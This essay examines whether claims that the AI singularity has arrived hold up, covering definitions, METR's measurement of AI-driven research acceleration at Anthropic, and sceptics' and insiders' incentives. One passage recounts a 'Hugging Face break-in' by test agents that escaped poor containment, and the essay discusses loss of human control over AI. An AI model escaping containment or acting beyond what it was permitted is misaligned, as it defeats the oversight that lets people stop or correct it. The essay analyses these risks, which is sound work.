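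Altman had said much the same in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity": "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In AI circles, "takeoff" means the moment when AI begins to improve itself, but Fortune (2025) noted that Altman was not yet describing fully automated self-improvement. He expected gradual change, saying that "the singularity happens bit by bit" (quoted in TechRadar).

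The essay also made two dated predictions. Altman thought 2026 would likely bring systems that "can figure out novel insights", and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. The first has come true if new mathematics counts. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude found the proof, according to Williams, and others then verified it. The second prediction should be judged by Altman's own cautious wording, because The Indian Express reported a stronger claim, that such robots will be commonplace by 2027.

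Hassabis said in May 2026 that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity". He expected a change 100 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, according to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, calls the foothills remark "safer" than the other two. It is also harder to refute, because it sets no limit on how far away the singularity is.

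### One claim, six definitions

| Meaning of "singularity" | What would make it true now | What people observe in late 2026 | Arrived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own development | Progress is faster than it would be without AI's help | A doubled pace at Anthropic, mostly due to AI | Probably |
| Runaway self-improvement | Each AI generation speeds up the next by more than the last did, with little human help | People set the goals and check the results | No |
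| Loss of human control over progress | People order development to stop and it continues | Companies can still shut their systems down | No |
| A future nobody can foresee | Forecasts about AI do no better than guesses | Some forecasts still do well | No |
| People merge with machines | Implants make healthy people much more intelligent | Implants restore abilities that patients have lost | No |
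| Machines surpass people at all intellectual work | AI beats the best experts in every field | AI excels in some fields and fails in others | No |

Musk and Altman's case is strongest under the first definition, Axios's "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution". METR's November report attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

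The 80 percent refers to the *increase* in pace, not to all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI contributed nothing to the old pace, AI accounts for 0.8 of the 2, or about 40 percent of current progress. For AI to account for more than half, progress would have to be more than about 2.7 times as fast as before, which is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that AI improving mainly through AI is "certainly a thing slowly arriving". But he also said that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint, and that programmers have long done so with compilers, which translate their code for the machine. If self-acceleration is enough for a singularity, then computing entered one decades ago, and the claim that the singularity has arrived is true but much less alarming.

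Runaway self-improvement is a stronger condition that has not been met. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant, although it saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon" (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). A University of Sydney report (2026) objects that AI cannot yet learn while in use or make itself smarter. That objection applies to a single model, but Good's argument was about machines that design their successors, so a model that never changes after training could still contribute to an intelligence explosion.

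The Hugging Face break-in is the main evidence on human control. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing control of an AI is only part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these agents were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Marcus objected in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that a person at OpenAI launched the test and that ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack. Crowcroft blamed incompetence, since Britain's health service and financial regulator have run secure test environments for years.

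These are good reasons not to see the attack as an awakening. They are less reassuring about control, because a company that contains its agents poorly has also failed to control them. But losing control of some agents for a few days is different from losing control of technological progress. Rivalry complicates the question of whether people still control that progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry slowdown in September, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. If companies want to slow down but are afraid to do so alone, people have lost some control because they are competing with each other, not because machines have taken it.

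If the singularity means that nobody can foresee the future, Altman's forecasts count against his claim. He predicted in 2025 what AI would do in 2026, and he was largely right. He also expects the singularity to be "hugely positive", which is a forecast about a period that should be unforeseeable. METR's staff did not foresee the acceleration they found at Anthropic, but one surprise does not show that forecasting has failed in general.

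The claim about merging with machines is the easiest to judge. Kurzweil expects the merge by 2045, and Marcus says we are "clearly not there yet". Altman's phrase "the merge happens slowly" could include people who merely rely on chatbots, but a meaning that loose would again make the claim almost impossible to refute.

Marcus considers Good's definition the central one, because it requires machines that far surpass people at every intellectual activity. He calls the idea that we have reached that point "laughable". He tests it with ten tasks from his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. By his count, AI could do at most two.

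Such counts go out of date quickly. Live Science reported that the best AI system scored 30.2 percent in July on ARC-AGI, a test of learning unfamiliar skills on which people score close to 100 percent. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 62.7 percent for a newer system under its standard conditions. Evidence that AI lacks an ability one month is therefore weak evidence that it will still lack it the following year. But Good's definition requires AI to surpass people at everything, so one important exception shows that the claim is false today.

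### A threshold nobody notices

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people might enter a singularity without knowing it. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes his comparison with falling into a black hole. Someone who crosses the event horizon can never return, yet "everything still seems the same as before". Bostrom did not say this had happened. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but compares today's AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because the AI does not keep learning from its work.

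People can measure a threshold even if they don't feel themselves cross it. An astronaut falling into a black hole could calculate when she would cross the horizon if she knew the black hole's mass and her distance from it. Similarly, the feedback loop in AI research could become strong enough to sustain itself without anyone noticing at the time. With good enough data on research effort and progress, researchers could work out the date, perhaps years later.

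Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that we will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. He warned against relying on the feeling that we are at a critical point, because an exponential curve always looks steep ahead and flat behind. A quantity that doubles every year was an eighth of its present size three years ago and will be eight times as large three years from now. That is as true in 1990 as in 2026, so the feeling is no evidence that this year is special. Seth's argument does not apply to METR's finding, because METR measured a change in the pace.

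Vinge also thought the trigger would probably surprise even the researchers involved, but he expected the runaway that followed to be faster than any previous technical revolution. On his view, people could miss the start but would notice the consequences, so the claim that the singularity has arrived would become testable once somebody said how soon those consequences should appear.

Altman has not said this. In his gradual version, as Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, people could treat each new ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Windows Central reports that Altman has even suggested that artificial general intelligence may already have arrived without anyone knowing it. Either fast or slow progress would fit his claim, because slow progress can be described as the singularity happening "bit by bit". He could make the claim testable by predicting, for example, that AI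 research will be at least four times as fast in July 2028 as it was in 2024. If he never accepts such a test, his claim expresses a mood, and evidence cannot support or refute it.

### The speakers as witnesses

The heads of AI companies, like the researchers they employ, see unpublished results and benefit when people believe AI is about to transform the world. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Altman spoke, according to Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*. Axios reports that Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up working on self-improving AI, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

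Crowcroft accuses Musk and the AI companies of "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". That motive could explain why they would make false claims, but it does not show that the claims are false. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* recounts that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His resignation is good evidence that he believes this, but weaker evidence that he is right.

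A better test is whether the person would have made the same claim even if the singularity had not arrived. Marcus traces similar remarks by Musk back to 2017. Altman announced in June 2025 that the takeoff had started, about four months before METR's measurements show any acceleration at Anthropic, though OpenAI's data may differ. When someone reports the singularity's arrival year after year, their latest report gives us little reason to think it arrived this year.

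Staff reports are also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up work. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers said that AI made them three times as fast, well above the gain they reported in the value of their work. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, users of its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, while the company's overall progress had roughly doubled. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. In a May review, METR (2026) had already found that another Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

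Yet the insiders were right that AI was speeding up research. Mowshowitz points out that they had been saying so for some time, and he asks why outsiders were surprised when METR confirmed it. That is a reason to take the next insider report more seriously, though not to accept its numbers.

METR's investigation is the best example so far of turning testimony into evidence. Its researchers spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing what drives the speedup would risk giving other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

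Besides the indicators of automation that Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed, companies could publish the following without revealing their methods:

- what they mean by the singularity, and what result would make them withdraw the claim
- test scores for every model, including unreleased ones, with the date on which each finished training
- numerical predictions for the coming year, which an outside auditor could hold until the year is over

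Scores and dates show how fast a company is progressing but not its methods. Rivals could still speed up in response, so McCandlish's worry partly remains.

Some executives have begun to make narrower claims. *2027*, by The Random Archivist, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors on 28 October that AI was already improving the company's training and release speed, and that he expected further acceleration within twelve months. Google could show in a year whether he was right.

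### Confident dismissal

Sceptics have interests too. Huang, who called talk of the singularity "made up", heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on and would lose sales if AI development slowed. Such motives do not prove either Huang or Altman wrong.

Marcus's position is easier to test than most because he gives a deadline. He doubts there will ever be a single "magic moment", and says if there is one, it will not come this decade. Some of his evidence is weak. He argues that companies would not be rehiring staff if the singularity had come. Rehiring suggests that AI has not replaced most workers, but AI could speed up AI research while shops and banks were still hiring.

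The computer scientist Cal Newport writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI". This may well be true of their current methods and staff. But if he means that they never will be able to, only their success could refute him, and he and Altman should both tell readers what earlier observation would change their minds.

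The record of past dismissals is a reason for caution. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander complains that the psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted, with each generation of OpenAI's models since 2019, that AI would get much more intelligent. Alexander argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent again, and that AI will at some point exceed human intelligence. The last step does not follow from the others, because a quantity can keep rising without ever passing a given level, as in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains. Pinker's doubts were wrong, which counts against his judgement but does not prove Alexander's conclusion.

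Williams defends "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving quickly and that machines could in principle do whatever brains do, but doubts the combined claim that AI will soon automate most AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will transform the world within years. One reason for doubt is the claim's low starting probability, which Thorstad also stresses.

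He also knows of no decisive argument for this scepticism, so sceptics must allow that the believers could be right, and he thinks that possibility should weigh heavily in public decisions. In his view, even the strongest arguments show only that the believers are wrong about speed and scale. AI could still be heading where they say, but more slowly and unevenly.

The first limit follows from Bayes' rule. Someone who responds to every new result by repeating that extraordinary things are rare is no longer updating on the evidence, and neither is a believer who dismisses every delay as minor.

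The second limit is less demanding than it looks, because almost any improvement in AI would make the believers "directionally correct" and almost any delay would satisfy someone who expects slower progress. Both sides need to make numerical predictions. For example, a sceptic could predict that progress at Anthropic will fall back below 1.5 times its old pace by the end of 2027, and a believer could predict that it will exceed 3 times that pace by then. Another investigation like METR's could then prove at least one of them wrong.
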